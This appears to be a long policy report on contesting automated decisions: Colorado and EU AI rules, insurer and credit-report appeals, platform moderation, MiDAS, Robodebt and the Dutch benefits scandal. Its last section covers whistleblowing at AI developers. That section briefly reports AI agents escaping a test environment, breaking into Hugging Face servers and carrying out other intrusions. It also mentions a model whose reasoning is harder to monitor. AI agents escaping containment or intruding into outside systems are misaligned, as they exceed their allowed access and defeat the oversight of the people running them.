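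The Chamber also wants companies to name only categories of data sources, such as "consumer reporting agencies", instead of the particular broker. That would protect relationships with suppliers, but it would defeat the right to correct data, because an applicant with a stranger's debt on her record has to know which company holds it.

The act largely reflects the argument about fraud. It excludes activities relating to fraud-prevention technology from the decisions it covers, and no company has to disclose anything that would compromise a fraud-prevention programme required by law. These exemptions protect banks from criminals who want to learn what triggers a fraud alert. But an honest applicant whom the software mistakes for a fraudster may also have no right to a review, although she is in much the same position as the Uber drivers who won in Amsterdam.

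Critics also worry that appeal rights discourage the use of tools that decide better or faster than people. Reason Foundation's *Colorado’s attempt to regulate AI harms innovation, won’t protect consumers* argues that slower adoption would delay people's access to housing, jobs and public services. Its evidence is that AI makes customer service staff and other workers more productive, which doesn't show that software assesses loan applicants well. The study of bail hearings described earlier supports the critics' worry much better, because most judges who overrode the algorithm reduced accuracy by doing so. If loan officers are no better than those judges, some successful appeals will replace correct decisions with wrong ones.

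The October draft presumes that software influenced a decision if the person deciding looked at its output and reached the same result. Crenshaw objects that this penalises accuracy, since a good tool and a careful loan officer will usually agree. They usually will, but the bank can rebut the presumption by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. Only the bank could show this, which is why the burden of proof mattered so much in the Uber case.

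### The case for checks before use

In an early critique, *Slave to the Algorithm?* (2017), technology law scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued that most people lack the time, money and expertise to use a right to an explanation, so granting one can create an illusion of control. They saw more promise in the GDPR's rules on impact assessments, certification and privacy by design, which put the work on the organisation. Green's proposal that agencies justify an algorithm before adopting it rests on similar reasoning.

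Checks before use can prevent errors that appeals would miss. In the earlier example, appeals corrected 30 of a bank's 100 wrong refusals. Suppose 40 of the 100 happened because the bank's model treats parental leave as unemployment. At the same rate, appeals would correct 12 of those 40. A test that caught the fault before launch would prevent all 40, including the half whose applicants would never have appealed. The test would not help the other 60 applicants, some of whom have unusual circumstances that no tester would anticipate, but appeals would correct 18 of those refusals. Together, the test and appeals would prevent or correct 58 wrong refusals, compared with 30 for appeals alone.

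A company can also test whether a model treats one ethnic group worse than another, which no applicant can do because the test requires data on thousands of people, including their ethnicity. The EU's recent changes to the AI Act allow companies to process personal data for this purpose where strictly necessary.

The AI Act relies mainly on checks before use. Before selling a high-risk system, a developer must identify and reduce its risks, examine the training data for bias, test the system's accuracy, document how it works and design it so that people can oversee it. Deployers must monitor the system and keep its logs. Public bodies, and companies that score creditworthiness or price life and health insurance, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights before first use. The Act bans a few uses outright, including software that infers employees' emotions at work, except for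 medical or safety reasons. A ban makes sense where the method is unsound, because every appeal would expose the same defect.

The bans have applied since February 2025, but the duties for high-risk systems have not started. Those for Annex III systems are delayed to 2 December 2027, and Society for Computers and Law's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reports a delay to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as lifts and toys. The European Commission says the delay will allow technical standards to be ready first. Until the duties apply, nobody can say how well these checks work in practice.

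There are reasons to doubt checks before use. For most of the uses in Annex III, developers will assess their own compliance, so they have much the same conflict of interest as a reviewer on the bank's payroll. New York City has required yearly independent bias audits of some hiring software since 2023. Wright and colleagues examined 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024) and found that only 18 had posted an audit. Many of the others may have had no duty to post one, because the law covers only software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. A company can therefore avoid checks in the same way as it can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, by saying that a person decides.

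### The facts in dispute

Both sides have made concessions. The Chamber asked for a safe harbour for companies that follow the risk framework of NIST, the US standards agency, and following that framework is a form of check before use. The Chamber also wanted human review to be among the first duties to start if Colorado had to phase in its rules. The privacy group EPIC and two allies think the draft rules still let deployers avoid responsibility, but they called the rules a positive step. Laws based on checks before use also make allowances for cost. Colorado's 2024 law did so for small deployers, and the EU has just extended some of its exemptions for small companies to slightly larger ones.

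They still disagree about how often the software is wrong, which affects how much a business spends to correct each mistake. If a review costs a bank $50 and half of all appeals succeed, the bank spends $100 for each refusal it reverses. If one in twenty succeeds, it spends $1,000. But a lender sees repayment only from people it lends to, so nobody can know how many of the applicants it refused would have repaid unless it lends to some of them as an experiment. Colorado's repealed assessment requirement would at least have made companies write down how they measured performance.

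The case for checks before use also assumes that most people wronged by automated decisions don't appeal. Business groups worry that many people will appeal correct decisions.

The remaining disagreement is about whether appeals reveal faults in the system. In Idaho they did, when a lawsuit by a few people overturned a formula that the state had applied to thousands. But a bank that quietly reverses one refusal at a time never has to look for a pattern, and Colorado's act doesn't make companies report how many people appeal or win. The August draft rules would have made companies record the evidence and reasons in every review. The Chamber asked the attorney general to cut back those records because they could be used against companies in court, but investigators could also use them to find the same mistake repeated across many files.

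## What happens when people contest automated decisions

American health insurers, credit bureaus and social media platforms handle millions of complaints and appeals. Their records offer some evidence on whether people appeal, whether appeals find errors, and whether anyone then fixes the cause, but few of them show whether software made the original decision.

### A high success rate with few corrections

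Suppose a health insurer wrongly refuses to pay for 2,000 treatments. Patients appeal 10 per cent of those refusals, and 80 per cent of the appeals succeed, so the insurer corrects 160 refusals (2,000 × 0.1 × 0.8). It can truthfully say that 80 per cent of appeals succeed, but it has corrected only 8 per cent of its mistakes. Deciding every appeal correctly would raise that share only to 10 per cent, whereas doubling the number of appeals would raise it to 16 per cent if the same proportion succeeded.

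Nobody knows how many refusals were wrong, because an insurer can count only its refusals, the appeals and the reversals. An insurer might count 10,000 refusals, 1,000 appeals and 800 reversals. If everyone with a good case appealed, 800 refusals were wrong and the insurer has corrected them all. If the people who appealed were typical, 8,000 were wrong and it has corrected a tenth of them. The published figures would be the same either way. People probably appeal more often when they have a strong case or a doctor willing to argue it, so the true number is likely to be somewhere between 800 and 8,000.

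A reversal doesn't prove that the first decision was a mistake. The patient may have sent a document that was missing the first time, or the insurer may have decided that the case wasn't worth fighting.

### Health insurance refusals

About 33 million Americans, most of them over 65, have Medicare Advantage, the privately run version of the government's Medicare insurance. Nearly all of them need the insurer's approval in advance for some services. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy research organisation KFF, reports that insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million requests that year. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of the refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7 per cent of the refusals that were appealed. That comes to about 380,000 reversals, or 9 per cent of all refusals.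 Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data don't separate those requests from the rest.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices* (2026) reports a lower reversal rate of 67 per cent for Medicare Advantage in 2025. The figures cover only the largest insurers and non-urgent requests, so the drop doesn't show that anything changed. In the same data, insurers reversed 47 per cent of appealed refusals in Medicaid, the programme for people on low incomes, and 43 per cent in the federal insurance marketplace. Medicare Advantage is the only one of the three programmes where a case goes automatically to an independent reviewer if the insurer rejects the appeal. The health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers examine appeals more carefully. If so, independent review can also help people whose cases never reach the reviewer.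 But the three programmes serve different patients, which could explain some of the gap.

The inspector general also studied requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities, where patients recover after leaving hospital. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* covers 19 insurers in June 2024. According to PALTmed (2026), they had about 86 per cent of all Medicare Advantage members. The insurers refused 12 per cent of the requests. People appealed 18 per cent of the refusals and won 95 per cent of those appeals, so about 17 per cent of all refusals were reversed.

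Reversal rates were much lower for two costlier kinds of care. Insurers reversed 43 per cent of appealed refusals for rehabilitation hospitals and 36 per cent for long-term care hospitals, according to the American Hospital Association (AHA). More of those refusals may have been right, or insurers may fight appeals harder when more money is at stake, but the reversal rates alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

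Insurers show little sign of learning from the appeals they lose. They reversed more than 80 per cent of appealed refusals in every year from 2019 to 2024. Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials* reports that UnitedHealth, the largest insurer, reversed 99.7 per cent of its appealed nursing-facility refusals. A company that loses nearly every appeal has had ample notice that something is wrong with its first decisions, or at least with how it collects the paperwork for them.

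### The lawsuit over nH Predict

NaviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, processed half of the nursing-facility requests in the inspector general's study. Its software, nH Predict, estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving hospital. In November 2023, patients and their families sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used the tool in place of doctors and that more than 90 per cent of the resulting refusals were wrong. They based that percentage on refusals reversed on appeal, but also alleged that only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. Those who appeal are such a small and self-selected group that their success rate is very weak evidence about the other refusals.

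UnitedHealth denies that nH Predict makes its coverage decisions. The judge held that federal Medicare law ruled out several claims, but let two contract claims continue because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. The main question is therefore who made them, and the patients may not have to prove that the software was inaccurate.

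Patients suing UnitedHealth have obtained some of the evidence they wanted about its nH Predict tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires the company to hand over documents on how the tool works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors, along with records of how the company rewarded staff who used it. The patients don't get the tool's source code, rules or data, so they may learn why UnitedHealth wanted it but won't be able to test it.

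The inspector general's findings don't settle the dispute because they concern admissions, whereas nH Predict estimates the length of a stay. Becker's also reports that naviHealth refused 73 per cent of requests for long-term care hospitals and 68 per cent for rehabilitation hospitals. UnitedHealth gave the court evidence that naviHealth doesn't use nH Predict for either, so something else must explain those refusals.

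Three years after the patients sued, no court has decided whether UnitedHealth broke its promise. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the patients objected that UnitedHealth was trying to add a new defence more than a year after the deadline. On 1 September, the court allowed the new defence and postponed a deadline for the patients' expert evidence (*Scheduling Order*, 2026).

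### Credit report disputes

Disputes over credit reports show how a right to correct records works on a very large scale. They are only an analogy for contesting automated decisions, because people are disputing data that a lender may later use, not the lender's decision. Tens of millions of people send disputes to the credit bureaux each year, according to *What States Can Do to Stop Credit Reporting Abuses* (2026), from the consumer law group NCLC. The bureaux don't publish the results of these disputes.

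The available figures cover only people who complained to the CFPB. It received 5.8 million complaints about credit reporting in 2025, many of them from people who complained more than once. Of the complaints it forwarded to companies, the companies closed 40 per cent with relief other than money, such as a change to the record, and 51 per cent with only an explanation (CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026)). CFPB's *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025) examines 4.6 million complaints about the three largest credit bureaux and classes about 52 per cent as coming from people who said they had already tried to fix a disputed record with the bureau.

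ProPublica (2026) describes the case of Rebecca Sheppard, a Colorado accountant whose credit report included a $240,000 student loan that belonged to her former husband. All three credit bureaux told her they had verified the debt as hers, although the loan's account manager later confirmed in a letter that it wasn't. She sued in January 2026. In 2021 one of the three, TransUnion, had 171 workers responding to disputes over 38 million entries. If they had checked each entry themselves, each worker would have had to check nearly 900 every working day.

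Relief rates have changed faster than the number of errors plausibly could. The three credit bureaux reported relief in 25 per cent of complaints in 2019 and less than 2 per cent in 2021, according to ABA Banking Journal (2022). Rates then rose under closer supervision. ProPublica found that Experian's rate fell from nearly 20 per cent to below 1 per cent after the Trump administration froze most of the CFPB's work in 2025. Equifax, which had just signed a binding settlement with the CFPB over its handling of disputes, showed no similar drop.

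The bureaux blame credit repair firms, which charge customers to dispute entries, including accurate ones. The CFPB agrees that these firms and new AI tools have inflated the numbers. It also says that companies defined relief differently, and that the three bureaux together gave relief in 2.1 million complaints in 2025, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Some of Experian's fall may therefore reflect a change in how it labelled its responses. Even so, the contrast with Equifax suggests that a right to correction depends heavily on a regulator enforcing it.

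### Social media moderation

The best large body of evidence on automated decisions comes from social media. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user can complain to a platform free of charge if it removes her post, suspends her account or leaves up something she reported. Qualified staff must supervise the platform's response to the complaint. She can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, but that body's decision doesn't bind the platform.

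Users appealed 165 million decisions internally in the Digital Services Act's first two years, and platforms reversed 30 per cent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). No court system could have corrected nearly 50 million decisions in that time. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* calculates from the platforms' filings that, in the second half of 2025, they reversed their decisions in 39.1 per cent of the 45.3 million complaints with a known outcome. TikTok reversed 46.2 per cent and YouTube 9.6 per cent.

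*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) found that software alone handles 91 per cent of the decisions TikTok reports, which makes TikTok the most useful case. TikTok's two official reports disagree about how often it acted on its own initiative in the six months covered, with one giving 169 million actions and the other 259 million. Users made 15.4 million complaints, equal to 6 to 9 per cent of those actions, and TikTok reversed about 7.1 million decisions, or 3 to 4 per cent. Many of the uncontested removals were presumably correct, so these figures don't measure how many errors remain.

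Other platforms' reports are even harder to use. X labelled nearly all its decisions as not automated, although it made them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram described extensive automation in one report and recorded no fully automated decisions in the other.

| System and period | Share contested | Success rate | Reversals as a share of all decisions | Did software decide? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
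| Medicare Advantage, 2024 | 11.5% of refusals | 80.7% | 9% | Not recorded | KFF |
| Medicare Advantage nursing facilities, June 2024 | 18% of refusals | 95% | 17% | Not recorded | HHS OIG |
| Credit reporting complaints, 2025 | Unknown | 40% | Unknown | An analogy only | CFPB |
| TikTok, second half of 2025 | 6–9% of actions | 46.2% | 3–4% | In 91% of cases | Maynard; Trujillo and colleagues |

Business groups can point out that platforms suspended users 1.65 million times in the same half-year for making plainly unfounded complaints, nearly always on YouTube. But YouTube judges which complaints are unfounded, so it isn't clear how many of them were really abusive.

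Very few users take disputes to an outside body. They sent 14,989 in the half-year, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints decided. Users won 85.5 per cent of the disputes that ended in a decision, but most of those wins may have been by default. The *Transparency Report* (2026) of Appeals Centre Europe, one of these bodies, covers about 10,300 decisions made between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72 per cent of them, the platform never sent the disputed content, so the centre decided in the user's favour without examining it. When the centre did see the content, it disagreed with the platform 59 per cent of the time. Combining the two groups would give users a success rate of 88 per cent.

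Platforms also ignore many of the decisions they lose. Eder, Russo and colleagues report in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* that the final outcome matched the recommendation of the outside body User Rights in nearly 90 per cent of TikTok cases, but only about 13 per cent of cases on Meta's platforms, which include Facebook and Instagram. Eder and Russo work for User Rights, so they have an interest in drawing attention to this. But when a platform neither sends the evidence nor follows the decision, users gain almost nothing from their right to an independent hearing.

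### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using software called MiDAS to detect fraud. When a claim conflicted with an employer's records, the software sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer checked. If she didn't answer within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud without anyone looking at her case. She then owed the benefits plus a penalty of four times that amount, so somebody who had received $3,000 could owe $15,000 before interest.

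Claimants had 30 days to appeal. Many first heard of the accusation after that deadline, when the state took their wages or tax refund.

A federal lawsuit did more than individual appeals to end the practice. Claimants and a trade union sued in April 2015, and later that year the agency stopped letting software make fraud findings alone. The state's auditor general criticised the system in 2016. The agency then re-examined its past findings and reported in 2017 that 85 per cent of the 40,195 made by software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of the 22,589 in which staff had played a part. In 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million to settle a class action.

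Because the agency reviewed all these findings, whether or not anyone had appealed, its percentages are much better evidence of error than a reversal rate. Human involvement seems to have reduced mistakes but still left many. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the gap between 85 and 44 per cent may not be entirely due to their involvement.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

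The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, mostly between 2005 and 2019. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for childcare benefit and pass the riskiest to officials. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials didn't learn why the model had flagged an applicant.

Much of the damage came from people applying a harsh rule. A parent who couldn't prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs had to repay the whole year's benefit. Somebody who had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200 could owe all of it. Families lost their homes, and a disproportionate number of them had immigrant backgrounds.

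Parents did appeal to independent judges, but the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, and the tax authority often withheld parts of parents' files. The scandal suggests that an independent hearing isn't enough, because judges won't correct an error if they think the law requires it.

Several outsiders and one insider exposed what the appeals had not. In 2017, the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of a group of 232 parents. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws pursued the story with two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten. Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, had also written in 2017 that the authority had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her managers didn't follow the advice, and her memo became public only in 2020. The government resigned in January 2021.

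### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's government ran the Robodebt scheme from 2015 to 2019. Software compared the fortnightly earnings that welfare recipients had reported with their annual tax records. If the two didn't match and the recipient didn't supply payslips, the software spread the year's income evenly over 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no work. The software would divide her A$26,000 by 26, calculate that she had earned A$1,000 every fortnight, and bill her for benefits she was entitled to.

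In 2021, Australia's Federal Court found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it.

The appeals worked here, at least for the people who brought them. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that an average could not prove a debt, and he ruled the same way in four more cases that year. The tribunal didn't publish decisions made at Carney's level, so other recipients couldn't cite them. The government didn't challenge the rulings before a higher body, where a decision would have been public. The scheme ran for more than two years after the first ruling. In Idaho, by contrast, the court extended its order to everyone in the programme.

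Public test cases ended the scheme. Victoria Legal Aid, a state-funded legal service, sued on behalf of Madeleine Masterton in early 2019, and the government cancelled her debt, which left the court with nothing to decide. Victoria Legal Aid then sued on behalf of Deanna Amato. In November 2019 the government stopped relying on averages alone and conceded that Amato's debt was invalid. It later agreed to refund what it had collected and, in September 2025, to pay A$475 million in further compensation.

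A royal commission reported in 2023 that government lawyers had doubted in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging was legal. It also reported that Colleen Taylor, an employee who worked on the debts, had warned senior officials in 2017. An effective way to report the flaw could have spared hundreds of thousands of people having to contest a debt.

### Which procedures people consider fair

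Researchers have mostly studied what people think of appeals rather than whether appeals correct mistakes. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues asked 223 people to judge different combinations of humans and algorithms enforcing a policy. The decision-maker's profile affected how able and honest people thought the decision-maker was, which in turn affected how fair they thought the process was. The type of model and the source of its data made no clear difference.

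*Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Draws and colleagues, 2023) tested the effects of contestability and human oversight separately, using loan application scenarios shown to 267 people. Being able to contest the decision made the procedure seem fairer, but the researchers found no evidence that human oversight did. *What's the Appeal?* (Lyons, Wijenayake and colleagues, 2022) found that people preferred a quick human review that they could take part in. One reason they gave was that it offered the best chance of a favourable result.

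Appeals don't always improve people's opinion of a system. *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios, 2020) tested several forms of appeal in simulated social media moderation, and none made the decision seem fairer than having no appeal. Participants who wrote appeals often objected to the rules or to automation itself, which a reviewer looking at one post can't change. The results of the loan and moderation experiments may differ because reading about a right to appeal is more pleasant than using one.

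These findings could help designers encourage more people to appeal, but they don't show how accurately reviewers decide appeals, since a polite reviewer who upholds every wrong refusal might score very well.

### Studies that would settle the questions

Most people don't appeal, at least in the systems that publish a usable figure. Nobody knows how many of the people who don't appeal had a good case. A regulator could find out by having an insurer include a completed appeal form with the refusal letters to a randomly chosen half of patients, and send the other half the usual letter. If the extra appeals prompted by the form succeeded about as often as the usual ones, the insurer would be leaving many errors uncorrected. If they nearly always failed, most people who don't appeal now would be right not to.

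Appeals find very large numbers of errors, but a study of how many they miss has to include decisions that nobody contested. Independent reviewers could reconsider a random sample of refusals without seeing the original answer. The Federal Trade Commission did something similar in 2012, when it helped 1,001 people check their credit reports. Of these people, 26 per cent found at least one potentially serious error. For automated decisions, researchers would also need to record what the software recommended and whether anybody changed it.

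The evidence that organisations fix the cause of an error is the weakest. Insurers' reversal rates have stayed steady, and Robodebt continued for two years after its first defeat, which suggests that organisations often don't fix the cause, though the Idaho case shows that a court can make them. The inspector general has asked the agency that runs Medicare to collect data on individual requests, including which contractor handled each one, but the agency has neither agreed nor refused. If it also recorded the software version and the reason for every reversal, researchers could see whether a fault exposed by appeals was still causing refusals months later.

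## Company reporting channels and confidentiality: the developers' case and the disputes at OpenAI

Sandra Palmen at the Dutch tax authority and Colleen Taylor, who worked on Robodebt, both warned people above them, as most employers ask worried employees to do, but those people didn't act on the warnings. AI developers also want staff to raise concerns inside the company first, and they have better reasons for this than a benefits agency does.

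### The case for keeping concerns inside

Some of what a frontier developer's staff know is dangerous in itself. For example, a researcher's tests might show that a new model could help somebody make a biological weapon. The evidence would be the prompts that got past the safeguards and the model's answers, so posting it online would warn the public but also teach the method to anyone who wanted it. Other secrets are valuable but not dangerous in themselves. An improvement in a model's design may take years of failed experiments to find, yet fit into one chat message that a rival or a foreign government could use at once.

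Employees also tend to see only part of a system. Someone who tests a raw model may not know that a filter will block the answers they are seeing once the product is released. A colleague who knows about the filter can explain this in an afternoon, while a journalist might take weeks and still get it wrong.

The last part of the argument is that if safety researchers could send files to outsiders whenever they judged it important, so could a spy who had joined the safety team. Spying is a realistic threat. In October 2026 police arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of bugging a meeting room, who has pleaded not guilty. If a company forgave every leak made with a good motive, people who leaked for other reasons would soon claim good motives too.

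People outside the companies accept some of this. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, the institute behind the guide to whistleblower legislation, says he knows of no law that protects disclosures to private safety organisations, and he thinks the law probably shouldn't protect them (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

The point about expertise is the weakest, because the experts often don't make the decision. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Months earlier, two employees had warned executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026)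 attributes this account to a letter by members of Congress that cites the *New York Times*. If it is accurate, the internal channel brought a sound warning to executives who had a release date to meet, which is a reason to let experts judge a concern without giving executives the final say.

The arguments about secrecy and security are much stronger, but they count mainly against publication and less against a confidential report to a government office that can keep secrets.

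### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers for alleged leaks. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety, and Pavel Izmailov had spent time on the safety team. Woo and Palazzolo first reported the dismissals in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, but couldn't establish what either researcher had leaked.

Aschenbrenner later said the leak was a harmless brainstorming document, which he had shared with three outside researchers about six months before. He had also written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to keep out foreign spies, and had shown it to board members. By his account, the company told him that the memo was why it dismissed him instead of giving him a warning. OpenAI said in July 2024 that the concerns he raised had not led to his departure.

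Both accounts could be partly right. Sharing the document may have broken the rules, and the memo may have determined the penalty. An employer with two grievances can choose which one to cite. The six-month gap weakens OpenAI's account if the company knew about the document all along, but not if it had only just found out, and the public record doesn't show which is true.

### Exit agreements and vested equity

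A month later, the press revealed that OpenAI gave departing employees a document to sign that included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. Anyone who refused could lose vested equity, which they had already earned. Equity made up much of their pay, and because OpenAI was a private company, they could normally sell it only when OpenAI arranged a sale. The agreement also barred signers from revealing that it existed, so outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee kept quiet out of loyalty or because of a contract.

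Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who put nearly $2 million at risk, left in April 2024 and refused to sign. After the story broke, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Reporters then published company documents with his signature that contained such provisions. OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their equity, and released most of them from their promises. In August, according to CapEdge, Altman said the company had removed the non-disparagement clauses and the terms that let it cancel equity. By then, anonymous whistleblowers had also complained to the US securities regulator, as Whistleblower Network News reported.

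OpenAI never carried out the threat, but that is a poor defence because a threat can work without being carried out. A person deciding whether to sign couldn't know that the company wouldn't use it.

The employees won this dispute more clearly than any of the others, probably because it was about documents. Once the contracts were public, anyone could read the terms, and Kokotajlo didn't have to prove what an executive had been thinking.

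### The "Right to Warn" letter

Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Two of the signatories came from DeepMind, and about half of the 13 stayed anonymous, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). They argued that confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks they feared weren't yet illegal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

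1. The company will not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by withholding vested equity.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way for current and former employees to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let people raise concerns publicly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
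4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

The fourth principle is the hardest for a company to accept, because it doesn't settle who decides that the other processes have failed. When a safety team considers an employee's warning and rejects it, the employee will often think the process failed, while the team will think it worked. The letter conceded that people should avoid disclosing secrets unnecessarily and should first use an adequate anonymous channel if one exists. The second principle is therefore the most important, because a company with a channel that staff trusted would rarely face disclosures under the fourth.

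### What the companies promise

OpenAI announced an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors in March 2024, before the dispute over exit agreements. That October it published a policy on raising concerns, which forbids retaliation and confirms that staff may go to government agencies.

Anthropic made its main promises in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which governs how it handles dangerous capabilities. In the October 2024 version, the company promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy, protection from retaliation, and a route to the board if the report concerned the official in charge. It also said that no non-disparagement clause would stop anyone from raising safety concerns. Some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses, and in July 2024 the company said it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

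Google DeepMind and Meta rely more on general codes of conduct, which let employees report anything from bribery to harassment anonymously and forbid retaliation. Because Meta and Google's parent company are publicly traded, federal law also requires their boards' audit committees to accept anonymous complaints from employees, but only about accounting and auditing. That law therefore doesn't guarantee an engineer at Meta a way to report a dangerous model to the board. xAI said in its August 2025 risk framework that employees have whistleblower protections if they tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. That wording leaves out serious threats that are not imminent.

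On paper, OpenAI and Anthropic have gone furthest towards meeting the four principles, and both did so in the year their exit agreements became public. They largely meet the first principle but only partly meet the second, because a hotline to the company is not a channel to an independent organisation. The fourth principle would require the promises to cover publishing confidential information, and none of these promises does.

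Anonymity also protects whistleblowers less at a frontier developer than at a bank. If only four people ran a test, their manager can probably guess which of them reported the results. Most of these promises date from 2024 and 2025, and a company can generally change its own policy whenever it likes. California law now requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous channel regardless of their policies.

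### Two departures in 2026

OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led product policy, in early January 2026. She had opposed its plan to allow sexual content in ChatGPT, and Sayidali and colleagues say she had also raised concerns about child safety. According to the *Wall Street Journal*, as summarised in Newser's *OpenAI Fires VP Who Wasn't on Board With 'Adult Mode'* (2026), the company cited sexual discrimination against a male colleague as the reason. Beiermeister called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised. Landymore, writing for Futurism, adds that the dismissal followed a leave of absence.

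The timing supports Beiermeister only weakly, because senior policy staff often raise objections, so any dismissal is likely to come soon after one. Outsiders can't check the allegation, which depends on what happened between two colleagues. She might also struggle to show that arguing against a lawful product was a protected disclosure.

Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at both OpenAI and Anthropic, avoided the risk of dismissal by resigning from Anthropic, which he announced on X in early September 2026. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "gambling with our lives", according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. The post went viral, and Coxon later spoke to lawmakers. Soon after the post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down. Coxon's post was probably not the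 only reason, since the companies were disclosing new break-ins by their agents in the same weeks.

Coxon could speak freely partly because his message was an opinion about the speed of the whole industry, which he could give without revealing any test results. Resignation would help the researcher with evidence about biological weapons much less. His confidentiality agreement would still bind him after he left, and he would lose any unvested equity and his access to the system he was worried about. A critic who resigns is in some ways worse for a company than one who uses the hotline, because the company may first hear of the complaint on the news.

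### The October 2026 dismissals

OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety teams, and two had helped investigate the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR and Redwood Research, outside research organisations that OpenAI had allowed to examine its records of the breach for six days.

Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises *Wall Street Journal* reporting, traces the case to a September news article about Astra, a new OpenAI model. According to the article, Astra's design improved its performance but made its reasoning harder for people to see. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. Its security team called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal,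 an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood. According to Constantin, it found that they had set messages in their chats with Greenblatt to disappear.

The three published a letter to OpenAI's safety committees on 8 October, and each wrote separately on X about the reason the company had given. Their accounts, drawn from NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), differ a good deal:

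| Researcher | The reason OpenAI gave, by the researcher's account | The researcher's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balesni | He spoke too much to outside safety organisations, so the company no longer trusted him | He never shared its intellectual property, and he removed sensitive details before sharing materials |
| Korbak | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job, and nobody told him what he had said wrong or when |
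| Wang | She accessed an executive's email | She once needed the access for work, and couldn't get the IT department to remove it |

OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told NPR that they had done so more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. The company denies dismissing them for speaking out. It also gave NPR a memo that a research leader had sent to staff the day before the researchers went public. In it, the research leader strongly agreed with the three's recommendations, including continued work with outside evaluators, and wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

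OpenAI seems to have put very little of its accusation in writing. Korbak says that the company gave him its reason verbally and that "nothing was put in writing". Balesni invited the company to write to them with any specific concerns and predicted that it wouldn't, because the dismissals were "pretextual". OpenAI's public statements don't identify the policy, the information or the person who received it. The company may have decent reasons for keeping these details out of a press release, since describing a leaked design would leak it again and accusing a named person of misconduct risks a defamation claim. But neither reason would prevent it from sending each of the three a private letter.

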